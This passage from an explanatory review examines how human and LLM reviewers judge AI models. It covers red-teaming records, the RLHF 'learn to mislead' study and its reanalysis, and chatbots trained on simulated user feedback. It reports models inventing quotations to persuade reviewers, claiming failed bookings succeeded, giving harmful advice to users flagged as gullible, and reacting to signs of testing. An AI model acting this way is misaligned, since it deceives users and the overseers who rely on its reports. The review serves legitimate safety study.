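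Many of the questions mix medicine with family life and are the kind that rarely appear in a licensing exam. One woman who had given birth by caesarean wanted a normal delivery next time and mentioned that everyone was telling her to have another child. Another person had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Someone with dengue asked whether eating papaya leaves would help.

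The human raters and two LLM judges marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The human scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with each judge's scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The two judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other. The judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, while the human raters gave lower and more varied scores.

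Despite this, the average scores from people and LLM judges put the three models in broadly the same order, with Llama 3.1 last. An average over hundreds of answers can be useful even when the individual scores are not. In direct comparisons, however, people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o as a judge preferred Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company.

Hamna and colleagues conclude that people noticed missing information and factual errors that the LLM judges overlooked. They may be right, but the low correlation does not prove it. The researchers chose not to write reference answers, so nobody can count who caught more errors. Scores can vary because raters distinguish carefully between answers or because they interpret the scale differently, and either would lower the correlation. The raters said that accuracy was hard to judge and that they were more confident about clarity, relevance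 and conciseness.

The workers' local knowledge also wasn't enough to translate real questions from a chatbot's records, because some required medical knowledge. They had trouble with phrases such as "how to take the shadow pill", which nobody can translate reliably without knowing which medicine it refers to. Many of the questions also made little sense outside the original conversation, and the researchers left the translated set out of the evaluation.

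### Faults of procedure

Some of the best-documented faults in tests come from the people who organise them. Hamna and colleagues gave their workers sample questions to explain the task. A sample about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites, and one about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. Removing near-duplicates only partly fixes this, because some repeated topics, such as loneliness in old age, are concerns many people share.

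Testers can also limit what a test shows by how they phrase their questions. Several participants in Bean and colleagues' trial mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" The answer addresses stress, but may not show whether the model would have recognised the real problem. Such leading questions are risky for patients and can hide a model's failures from testers.

A single attempt can also mislead. In the same trial, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A tester who sent only one of those messages would have recorded either a pass or a dangerous failure, with no sign that the other was possible.

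Catching an occasional failure takes more repeats than most people would guess. If a model fails on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries three times has a 73% chance (0.9³) of seeing no failure. The tester needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ganguli and colleagues partly allowed for this by showing workers two replies at every turn, which gave them twice as many chances to see a failure but also makes their success rate hard to compare with that of an exercise that shows one.

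Missing records make such differences impossible to check. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some reports never describe the instructions, while others withhold them to prevent misuse. To see whether the wording matters, the researchers rewrote instructions from five real exercises, including those of Ganguli and Kim, and had a language model follow them in 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. People might respond differently, but a report that omits the instructions leaves out something that can change the result.

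The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the rule for counting successes. Using one LLM judge's scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher as successful attacks, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

These last two cases come from published research, so scientific training does not prevent poor record-keeping. Lay testers can keep good records if the organisers make it easy. Kim and colleagues gave each participant a form for recording the target, the rating and the reasons for it. They also provided a browser extension that saved the whole conversation. Their table of participants lists the targets by product name, such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Another researcher could rescore the saved conversations, but companies often change the model behind a product, so repeating the test would require knowing the exact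 model version.

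## Experiments with models trained on reviewers' approval

The systems in the rating and testing studies did not change in response to the people judging them. But when developers train a model on reviewers' scores, the model can learn to exploit errors those reviewers share, and reviewers may then miss more of its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. A later reanalysis found serious faults in how they trained their models.

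### The tasks and the three rewards

Both tasks in the study have reference labels, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval. The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chooses between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, then writes an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answers. In the programming task, which uses the APPS benchmark, the model writes a Python program to solve an algorithm problem. The program counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

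Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- *R*\* is whether the output is correct.
- *R*_human is whether a reviewer with limited time approves it.
- *R*_train is an automatic score that imitates reviewers and replaces them during training.

A model that raises *R*_train without raising *R*\* may have learned to fool people, or it may only have found a quirk in the automatic score that a person would notice at once. In earlier work, for example, a model trained to score well on an automatic measure of summaries produced barely readable text. Only a study with human reviewers can show whether *R*_human rises too.

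For the reading task, the researchers built *R*_train in two ways. They trained a task-specific reward model on people's verdicts about arguments over QuALITY questions, and a general one on data from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one reviewer and another. It predicted the verdicts better than true correctness, whose correlation with them was only 0.49.

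The 35 readers were native English speakers recruited through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which is far too long to read in that time. The ten programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They had ten minutes to study a program and run their own tests on it. Only some of the students had experience with competition problems, so "familiar with the field" describes them better than "experts", the term Wen and colleagues use for both groups.

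These reviewers were probably more careful than most paid raters. The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, and dropped people who did badly in a practice round, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other.

The reviewers judged outputs that the model wrote before and after training, for 250 questions per dataset. They did not know which version had written an output, and none of them saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

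### False approval before and after training

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but reviewers approved more outputs and made more mistakes.

| Before → after training | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
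| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it got wrong. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the readers misjudged 58.5% of its outputs, which is worse than chance. Their overall approval rose by only 6 points in that setting, which suggests that they also rejected more of the right answers.

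The increase in error rates was widespread, so the averages don't just reflect a few gullible reviewers. Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward model, 76% of readers with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers. The programming result is the least statistically certain (*p* = 0.049) because it depends on so few people.

Reviewers also put in no less effort after the model's training. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after it. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The study tried only one time limit per task, so it does not show how much extra time would have helped.

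### How wrong outputs became harder to catch

The researchers also used reviewers' explanations of their verdicts to work out what had misled them. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. This evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training, but afterward it looked like real support. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model backed the wrong answer with made-up quotations that included figures for the British and Australian economies. A reviewer accepted the answer and cited the figures as a reason.

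The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which reviewers easily noticed. The trained model kept to one answer, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

On programming tasks, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

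The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but the reviewer could see from its clear structure that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program for the same problem passed 32.6%. The reviewer could not follow it, so they wrote three tests instead and approved the program when it passed all three.

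Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity instead of its output. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code. The method did little better than chance on the model trained for approval.

### A control trained on correctness

To check whether any further training would make a model more persuasive, whatever the reward, the researchers also trained models directly on *R*\* and had people review the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate rose much less than under *R*_train.

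The programming reviewers became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In the reading task, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and reviewers often chose "unsure". This makes the reading control less informative, because *R*\* did not reward the model's arguments and so did not train it to write persuasive ones. The study did not test a reward for correct answers with convincing arguments, which would have been closer to what a developer wants.

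### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally planned to extend the study to feedback from AI models. They reran the training for the reading task with the general reward model and saw the same pattern: *R*_train rose and correctness fell. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues published answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that always gives the same letter will get about half of a balanced set of two-option questions right without using the story.

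The cause was probably the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories and judge whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, according to the longer version of the reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so the estimate is unlikely to be far off.

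The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the output of the model being trained. Without the story, it could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but had no direct way to check whether it was right. The model being trained usually lacked the information to find the correct answer, so it could improve its score mainly by guessing and then arguing well.

Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions these features of the setup. That is not quite accurate, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which was given part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

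The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to review, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

### The corrected experiment

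For the corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They had to use a newer model, Llama 3.1, because the Llama 2 model in the original study could not process texts that long. They also changed the instructions so that the model had to reason before choosing an answer, and the reward model was told which of the model's quotations came from the story.

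| Reading task, general reward model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | about 52% | about 50% |
| Corrected setup | 49% | 72% |

The training reward also rose, so the model was now earning approval at least partly by being right. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as the training reward going up while correctness goes down, and this no longer happened.

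The researchers attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but another run casts doubt on that. They kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but correctness did not fall, so by their definition there was no reward hacking even with the information missing. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have mattered too. The researchers lacked the resources for the further runs needed to tell which, as each run took eight large processors about three days.

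Whether that extra run counts as reward hacking also depends on the definition. Wen and colleagues describe reward hacking as a large gain in *R*_train without a matching gain in *R*\*, so a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could still qualify. The comparison between the two newer runs clearly shows that access to the story made a large difference to accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings. They did not rerun the programming task or the task-specific reward model, which had also been trained without the stories. They also did not repeat the study with human reviewers.

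### The original researchers' reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the study was a "model organism", meaning a model in which researchers produce a problem to study it. They say they did not instruct the model to deceive, show it examples of deception or explicitly reward it for deceiving. In their view, using a reward that a model can exploit does not mean intending the result, since many ordinary rewards are exploitable.

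They also defend the setup as realistic. Reviewers with little time cannot check a long document for every answer, so a reward model without the document is in a similar position. Earlier experiments had also used judges who could not see the story. They argue that shortening the stories is realistic too, because common training software cuts long texts. The leading labs may have enough computing power to avoid this, but many other companies do not.

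The point about intention is reasonable, since nobody trained these models to mislead people or wrote the reviewers' errors into the reward. But the paper described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasted it with studies that induce misleading behaviour through unusual engineering, so a reader would not have expected most of the questions to be unanswerable.

The argument about realism is weaker. As Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study could look things up in the story, even if they could not read all of it. A reward model that never sees the story therefore imitates these reviewers poorly. Shortened texts may be common, but a company that tested its model and found it no more accurate than guessing would have good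 reason to look for the fault.

### Which conclusions survive

The reanalysis found no fault with the human study. Reviewers did not know which model they were judging, could consult the story and earned more for correct verdicts, but they still approved many more wrong outputs from the models after training than before. So these particular models did become better at misleading reviewers. The reward model had rewarded arguments that seemed convincing without the story, and many of them also convinced people who had it. This agrees with Lang and colleagues' theory of what happens when training relies on a judge who sees only part of the evidence.

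The reading results are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or of how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large, though they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The programming result is more reliable, because its reward was openly based on two easy tests and the known faults affected a minority of problems. However, nobody has rerun the experiment without those faults.

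The corrected experiment does not show that better training makes reviewers less likely to be misled. The false approval rate depends only on the questions a model gets wrong, which are 28% of the total for a model with 72% accuracy. The model's wrong answers could have become more convincing even as its accuracy improved. Testing this would require another human study, and none using the corrected setup appears to have been published. The original models were also small and are several generations old, so the figures would not apply directly to current models.

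### Models trained on simulated users

Companies can also train models on approval from users rather than paid reviewers. This feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, costs nothing to collect and may help a company build a product people enjoy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from it. Micah Carroll, a co-lead of this study, also co-wrote the reanalysis.

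The users in the experiment were language models. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the openings of about 128,000 conversations of four kinds:

- A user describes a problem such as gambling or anger to a chatbot therapist.
- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails, and only the chatbot can see the error.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time.
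- A user asks a political question that gives away their own opinion.

The chatbot, a version of Llama 3, continued each conversation. Another model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples of a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as examples of a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these examples, collected new conversations with it, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

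At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly every conversation, except for some about trying something harmful. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and theft, reported failed bookings as successful, left out the risks of harmful choices, and endorsed extreme political views. The same happened with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

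The booking case resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an AI that hides error messages, except that here the chatbot reports on its own work.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful examples from the training data. This reduced some of the harm, but in the booking conversations the chatbot switched from claiming success to discouraging people from booking, which the filter missed. One user wanted a festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. The chatbot suggested trying a shorter film before committing to a whole weekend, without mentioning that its tool had failed. The advice sounds considerate, and a reviewer who could not see the error would have little reason to object to it.

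### Telling susceptible users apart

Realistically, not every user would reward harmful advice, so the researchers also mixed susceptible and ordinary users in the therapy conversations. Each user had a short profile like those a chatbot might store in its memory. The profiles suggested that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

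Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. For example, the researchers gave the trained chatbot the same message twice, each time with a different profile of the user, a chef who had yelled at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the profile described him as independent, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When the profile described him as gullible, the chatbot blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

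Because the word "gullible" might have made susceptible users too easy to identify, Williams and colleagues replaced it with an arbitrary sign in a follow-up where half the users were susceptible. Susceptible users liked red, and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than before. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they replied. It still identified many of the susceptible users but often made mistakes, giving harmful responses in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

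Tests that average over all users can miss this behaviour completely. The researchers gave the chatbot two standard tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy, and one test of toxic language. Lower scores are better.

| | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
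| After training with 2% susceptible users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The trained chatbot looks very slightly safer than the original on these tests. The test questions contain nothing to suggest that the user is susceptible, so they do not trigger the harmful advice.

In a summary of the study on LessWrong, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share. A model needs enough examples to learn from, and a service with millions of users could supply them even if very few were susceptible. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) offers some indirect support from an experiment with LLM judges. The judge had a deliberate flaw that made it accept any answer that lacked the usual box around it. One model began to exploit the flaw after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it.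 The experiment shows how a model finds a judge's weak point, but no people reviewed the answers, so it doesn't show what weak points people have.

### How far simulated users can stand for real ones

The researchers told the simulated users how to respond, and their instructions made the susceptible ones reward harmful advice. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from people who give such feedback. It does not estimate how many real users are vulnerable, because the researchers chose the 2% figure themselves.

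Some of the situations were also artificial. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took up a harmful habit always had a good experience at first. Real users would eventually find out that they had no booking, and some would complain. A chatbot might also learn to exploit quirks of the language model playing the user that people don't share. In three of the four kinds of conversation, the simulated user was the same Llama model that the chatbot had started from.

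Williams and colleagues acknowledge the lack of realism and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. They did not use real people because repeatedly releasing such a chatbot would be expensive and raise ethical problems. They argue that manipulation can emerge even if only a small minority of users give this kind of feedback, and that some users plausibly would. People often like hearing that they are right, rate an answer before its consequences appear, and cannot see everything a chatbot does.

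That argument is convincing for flattery and hidden errors, which could affect almost anyone. It is less certain for the most extreme therapy conversations, because real users would have to keep rewarding a chatbot for encouraging them to steal or take heroin. A 2025 update to GPT-4o, described in a later section, caused a related problem in a deployed product, so the mechanism is not just hypothetical.

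### Why users and paid annotators create different incentives

A model in training normally has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only the errors that annotators make on average, such as trusting confident writing or leaving a source unchecked for lack of time. The conversation, and sometimes a stored profile, gives the model much more information about a user, so it can also exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

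A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that flattery raises a susceptible person's rating by 2 points and lowers everyone else's by 2. If *p* is the probability that the person is susceptible, then flattery changes the expected rating by

2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

If 2% of annotators are susceptible to flattery and the model cannot identify them, flattery lowers its score by an average of 1.92 points, so training discourages it. If a user's profile raises the probability that they are susceptible to 90%, flattery raises the score by an average of 1.6 points with that user, so training encourages it for similar users. This can happen even if the overall share of susceptible people stays at 2%, because the model can use profiles to choose whom to flatter.

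Individual reviewers' errors don't cancel out, because the model can give each person a different answer. A company could collect millions of mostly sensible ratings from its users and still train its model to mislead the few who are easiest to mislead.

Annotators also have a different stake in the answer than users do. A user with a drinking problem may want permission to drink, whereas an annotator reading the same conversation has no such wish and usually has guidelines to follow. A company can also train annotators and drop the careless ones, as Wen and colleagues did, but it can't do this with its users. None of this helps with errors that most annotators share.

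In the 2024 version of their paper, Williams and colleagues argued that annotators are harder to mislead than users, and that Wen and colleagues' figures were therefore probably a conservative estimate for user feedback. The comparison between annotators and users still makes sense, but the reanalysis undermines the inference because the figures came from a setup that made misleading people unusually rewarding.

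The distinction also doesn't hold when annotators talk with the model before rating it, as they did in some of Anthropic's early training. The model can then infer things about the annotators from what they write and adapt its answers to them, just as it would to a user.

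## Experiments with models that respond to who is reviewing them

A model can give different reviewers different answers without further training. The text it receives may show what the reviewer believes, how much the reviewer claims to know, or that the exchange is a test. If the model's answer depends on these cues, a reviewer can judge that answer perfectly and still be wrong about what answers other people will get.

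### The reviewer's opinion

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested how readily seven models drop an answer when someone suggests another. Each model answered multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business by picking one of four options. The researchers then offered a fifth option, which was always wrong, and told the model to keep its answer or switch.

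They also measured how sure the model was beforehand by asking it the full ten-option version of each question 100 times (50 times for GPT-5.4). If option *a* makes up a share *p*(*a*) of the replies, the model's uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H* = −(the sum, over every option *a*, of *p*(*a*) × log₂ *p*(*a*))

*H* is 0 when the model gives the same reply every time and 1 when it splits evenly between two options.

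| Questions on which the model switched | Seven models, *H* = 0 | Seven models, *H* above 0 | GPT-5.4, *H* = 0 | GPT-5.4, *H* above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

The effect of uncertainty varied widely between models. On economics, Llama 3.3 switched on 7.0% of the questions it was sure about and 77.2% of the others, while uncertainty hardly affected Olmo 3.1 on treatment or business questions.

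Guo and colleagues count only the switches at *H* = 0, where the model had been consistent, as pure sycophancy. They argue that other studies overestimate sycophancy by including the rest. The overestimate averages only 2 to 3 percentage points in their data, because most switches happened at *H* = 0.

Yielding can be reasonable when the model is unsure. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives answer A a 55% chance of being right. A person who is right on 80% of such questions, and whose errors are independent of the model's, prefers B. The odds on A become

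(55 ÷ 45) × (20 ÷ 80) = 0.31

which is a probability of 23%, so the model should switch. If it had started out 95% sure of A, the same calculation would leave A at 83%, and it should not. The opinion of someone who is right only half the time carries no information either way. A sensible model would therefore yield more when it is unsure and when the other person is an expert.

This reasoning is less helpful to a reviewer. The model usually can't check whether the reviewer is an expert, and an answer that follows the reviewer's opinion doesn't show what the model would have told someone with no opinion.

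### Claims of expertise

Guo and colleagues also varied the wording of the wrong suggestion while keeping the question and the suggested answer the same. In the neutral version, the user asked the model to consider another option. In the assertive version, the user said they believed that option was correct. In the third version, the user said that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had just reviewed the question and suggested it. Models generally switched more often as the wording became more authoritative, though the paper shows this only in graphs and gives no overall effect size. Authoritative wording affected GPT-5.4 only when the model was unsure, but it made Mistral 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 switch more often even when their answers had been consistent. The researchers describe this as a response to the user's expertise, although the expert in their prompt is someone else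 whom the user cites.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the user's claimed role. They put 500 medical questions to five models with downloadable weights, and a physician checked the false claim paired with each question. The table covers conversations in which the model first answered correctly and the user then disputed the answer. The odds are adjusted for differences between questions and between models.

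| Claimed role | Correct answers the model abandoned | Odds compared with a layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 5.05% | 1 |
| Nurse | 5.77% | 1.23 |
| Medical student | 8.15% | 2.19 |
| Physician | 9.01% | 2.62 |

The models kept their correct answers about 91% of the time even when a supposed physician disagreed. They deferred more to medical students than to nurses, which is hard to justify by how much each is likely to know. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, also served as the LLM judge for the whole study, and it had the lowest overall rate of yielding in conversations (0.41%). The judge agreed well with human raters (kappa of 0.866), so bias in its own favour is unlikely to explain much of that result.

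Smaller models can be far more deferential. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added the same wrong hint to medical exam questions and attributed it to people of different ranks. When they attributed the hint to a board-certified physician, the accuracy of three models fell to 15%, 29% and 34%. Attributing it to a first-year medical student had almost no effect. The size of the fall is unclear because Joswin et al. say they used only questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, but also report accuracy of roughly 60% without a hint.

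In one example, a model reasoned correctly about a diabetic patient's urine values, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted that reasoning. A reviewer who checked the reasoning but not the final letter would have approved a wrong answer.

Expertise does not always have this effect. According to *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, but describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4% in any model. A job title may influence models more than a word like "advanced", though the studies also differed in their models and prompts.

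### Answers that depend on the user's background

A user's background can affect a model's answer even when the user expresses no opinion. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than with no biography. The effect was weaker on science exam questions, where GPT-4's decline for less educated users was not significant.

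Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% with no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed outside the user's experience of small-village life. The researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

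In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) instead found that five of six models gave self-described experts fewer kinds of fact than novices. In April and May 2026, they asked each model for advice on quitting smoking while posing as twelve different people. They then used a program to count how many of seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms or nicotine replacement, each answer contained. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave novices an average of 4.17 and experts 2.74. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with 4.72 for novices and 4.92 for experts.

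The models may have assumed that experts already knew the basics. The study can't confirm this, because the twelve people also differed in occupation and smoking history, and the program only matched terms. Some of the differences between the answers users received may be appropriate. For example, GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to middle-aged and retired people, and American regulators have not approved those medicines for adolescents.

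Together, these studies suggest that experts who test a model under their own identity could judge it too harshly or too favorably. A lung specialist might mark down an answer about smoking for omitting facts that a retired postal worker would have received. On other questions, the specialist might approve a model that gives less educated people worse answers. A lay reviewer is more likely to receive the answers that lay users get, but may not notice what is missing or wrong.

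### Challenging an answer during a conversation

Many reviewers test a model by disputing its answer. In Ping and colleagues' study, models accepted a false claim in 6.99% of conversations where the user raised it after a correct answer, and in 2.53% of cases where the opening question included it. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the first includes only questions the model had already answered correctly. Ping and colleagues note that in an earlier study of the same collection of medical questions, models instead accepted false claims more often when the opening question included them.

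Invented evidence had opposite effects before and after the model answered. Citing several fake sources in an opening question raised the rate of yielding from 1.99% to 3.08%, but citing them after the model had answered lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. The models' written reasoning included closer scrutiny of the sources in the second case. A tester who disputes an answer by inventing a medical guideline may therefore find fewer failures than one who simply insists.

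Whether a model yielded depended more on the question than on the model. After a correct first answer, the odds of yielding were about 16 times as high for a question especially likely to make models yield as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for an especially yielding model as for an average model. Two testers using different questions could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

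### Noticing a misleading adviser

A model can also change the reviewer's mind. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this, the first three with American undergraduates. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to state falsehoods.

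On the first four questions the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. In the first two experiments the participant had been unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. In the third experiment the participant had been confident and correct on that question, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

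| Participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser who had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one who had been right four times. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row is not statistically significant. Feedback made people more cautious, but 61% of the unsure participants still followed an adviser after seeing it fail on every earlier question. The researchers estimate that about 40% of unsure participants would have switched by chance.

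Participants rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not give a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was misleading them, so the study does not show what share of them noticed. With feedback, the average rating was 3.0 for the adviser that had been right and 5.6 for the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the averages were 3.0 and 4.0, so people had some sense that the second adviser was less accurate, but they followed it just as readily.

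Even participants who knew that the adviser was often wrong could not tell why. When given feedback, they rated honest error (5.7) and deliberate instruction to mislead (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations for the adviser that was always wrong. A reviewer who cannot distinguish the two might report that a model working against the user merely needed better facts.

Participants resisted some false arguments. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with a participant on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Rejecting its false arguments did not make participants warier on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

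Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate initial answers, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. However, only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the study compares students with little knowledge to those with slightly more, and does not show how a physicist would do.

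People who had the right answer were harder to mislead when they were more confident in it. The researchers estimate that an adviser arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the right answer, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. But confidence is a poor guide for reviewers, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

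The adviser's tactics varied with the person and the position it had to defend. It acknowledged the participant's point of view more often when it was arguing for a falsehood. Conversations in which it flattered the participant in its first message were more likely to end in agreement, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. The adviser sometimes abandoned its position. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models instructed to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations.

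In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online and gave them all feedback, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was another person. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and the models' advice was meant to persuade them. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more informative for reviewers, because someone who questions a model about an unfamiliar subject without reference labels is in the same position as the participants who never found out which answers were right.

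### Measuring evaluation awareness

A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers can look for it in the model's written reasoning or internal activity, or they can show the model transcripts and ask which ones came from tests.

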